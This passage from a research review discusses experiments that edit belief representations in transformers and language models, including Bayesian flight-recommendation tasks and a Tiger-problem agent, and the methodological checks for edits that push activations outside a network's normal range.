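*Beliefs in feedback* comes closest to the graded test for predictions. The researchers trained small transformers on symbols from two interacting hidden processes, for which they could compute exact beliefs. They then replaced the belief about one process with a belief from another sequence and compared the transformer's prediction with the Bayesian one. For their main pair of processes, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the new target. When they moved the belief part of the way, in steps of one eighth, the edit closed between 81% and 99% of the gap at every step.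 At the halfway step, the output was at least 16 times closer to the correct intermediate prediction than to either extreme.

To write in the new belief, the researchers fitted a map from beliefs to activations. They describe this as crucial because a decoder sometimes picked out small variations that mirrored the belief but had little effect on the output, which means the information was present but largely unused. The edits failed for some processes. In one case, the edit left the prediction further from the target than no edit at all, and the researchers do not know why. They edited the last layer, after which the network only has to convert its activations into a prediction, so the results do not show that it would update the new belief correctly.

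Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar effects in language models not trained on such processes. They gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models and edited the beliefs at up to ten of the final positions. Edits in the last third of the layers moved the predictions towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief instead did not move them towards that target. After edits in early layers, later layers often restored information about the original prediction. A belief includes the prediction for the next symbol, so, as the paper points out, an edit may work by changing that prediction alone. The paper leaves open whether the rest of the edited belief affects later predictions.

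*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests this later use for exact states. In tasks where a model tracks a state through a series of moves, the researchers wrote a false current state into its activations. The model then applied the actual next move to the false state, so the effect of the same edit depended on the move, as expected if the model updates from the edited value. A Tiger version of this test would set the belief to 0.85 and check whether "left" then leads the agent to open a door and "right" leads it to keep listening.

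*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match with actions. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers, but it is not told the user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. A model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant made the same recommendation as that assistant 84% of the time, while a model trained on the users' true choices did so 69% of the time.

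Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to install a new belief by averaging the activations from 500 cases with a strong belief about one preference. They mixed this average into the model's activations across eight layers and more than 30 positions, because editing a single place had no effect. They scored each model on whether its recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would and stayed the same when it would not, weighting both kinds of case equally. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations scored 0.77, and the one trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. Mixing in random vectors of the same size barely changed the answers. Decoders could still read the belief in the upper layers, but editing it there no longer worked.

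The researchers also fed the decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's decision rule. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant from 0.69 to 0.78 for the model trained on true choices, but only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the other model. The first model therefore seems to contain useful information that it does not fully use. However, the decoder was trained on the ideal assistant's beliefs, so it may have contributed to the improvement.

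Even a perfect score on this task would not show that a model acts on its uncertainty. A flight's value is a weighted sum of its features, $o \cdot \theta$, where $o$ lists the features and $\theta$ the user's preferences. Its expected value is $o \cdot \mathbb{E}[\theta]$, which depends only on the average of each preference. A model could therefore make every recommendation correctly by storing these averages without storing how uncertain they are. The task also has no action, like listening, that is worth choosing only when the model is unsure.

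### Edits outside the network's normal range

The main objection to all these experiments is that an edit can produce a memory the network would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this often happens with a wide range of methods. Such a memory can be harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that normally do nothing, and these may produce the behaviour the researcher expected.

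Suppose a Tiger agent keeps the log-odds in two identical units and the decoder reads only one. Changing that unit from 3.47 to 0 leaves the other at 3.47, a combination that never occurred in training. The agent might then listen only because listening is its most common action. An agent that follows the optimal rule listens on about 73% of its steps, so one disrupted by the edit could easily respond correctly to edits from 0.97 to 0.85 or 0.5, which should make it listen. It is less likely to respond correctly by accident when an edit should make it open a particular door.

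This problem affects an attempt to edit uncertainty in a large language model. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) changed the activity of the neurons in Llama 3.1 70B that correlated most with uncertainty, to try to improve the model's exploration. Even small changes left the model unable to do the task properly. The paper interprets this as evidence that uncertainty is fundamental to how the model processes the task, but activations outside the normal range could also have caused the failure.

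The most common check is to make random edits of the same size, which shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect. A control direction can also be found with the same method as the real one. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* steered a language model along candidate belief shapes and along shapes found in null data. All eight candidates that qualified for the test had positive scores, but most of those scores overlapped with the scores for the null shapes. Only one candidate had both a positive score and independent evidence that its shape helped with prediction.

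Another check measures how unusual an edited memory is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of normal activations and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of an edited activation $a$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

This distance generalises the number of standard deviations from the mean. The library flags distances above 2 by default, which is too low for memories of 64 numbers. If those memories follow a normal distribution, a typical one has a distance of about 8 and would be flagged. The measure can also miss unusual memories. If the memories form two separate clusters, the mean lies between them, so an edited memory near the mean would have a small distance even though the network never visits that region.

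Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using only activations the network produced on real inputs. Some instead train a generative model of normal activations and use it to move edited activations back into the normal range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists both approaches and tests methods for detecting misleading edits on cases where the correct answer is known. For a Tiger agent, the researcher could restrict the edits to the five probabilities the agent normally encounters and transplant memories recorded at each of them.

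A result can still be valid when an edit takes the network outside its normal range. Li and colleagues' edits worked on boards that no legal game can reach, and the partial edits in *Beliefs in feedback* generally used beliefs that no sequence could produce. In both cases the researchers had predicted a specific output (a full set of legal moves in the first, a whole probability distribution in the second) that a damaged network would be unlikely to produce by chance.
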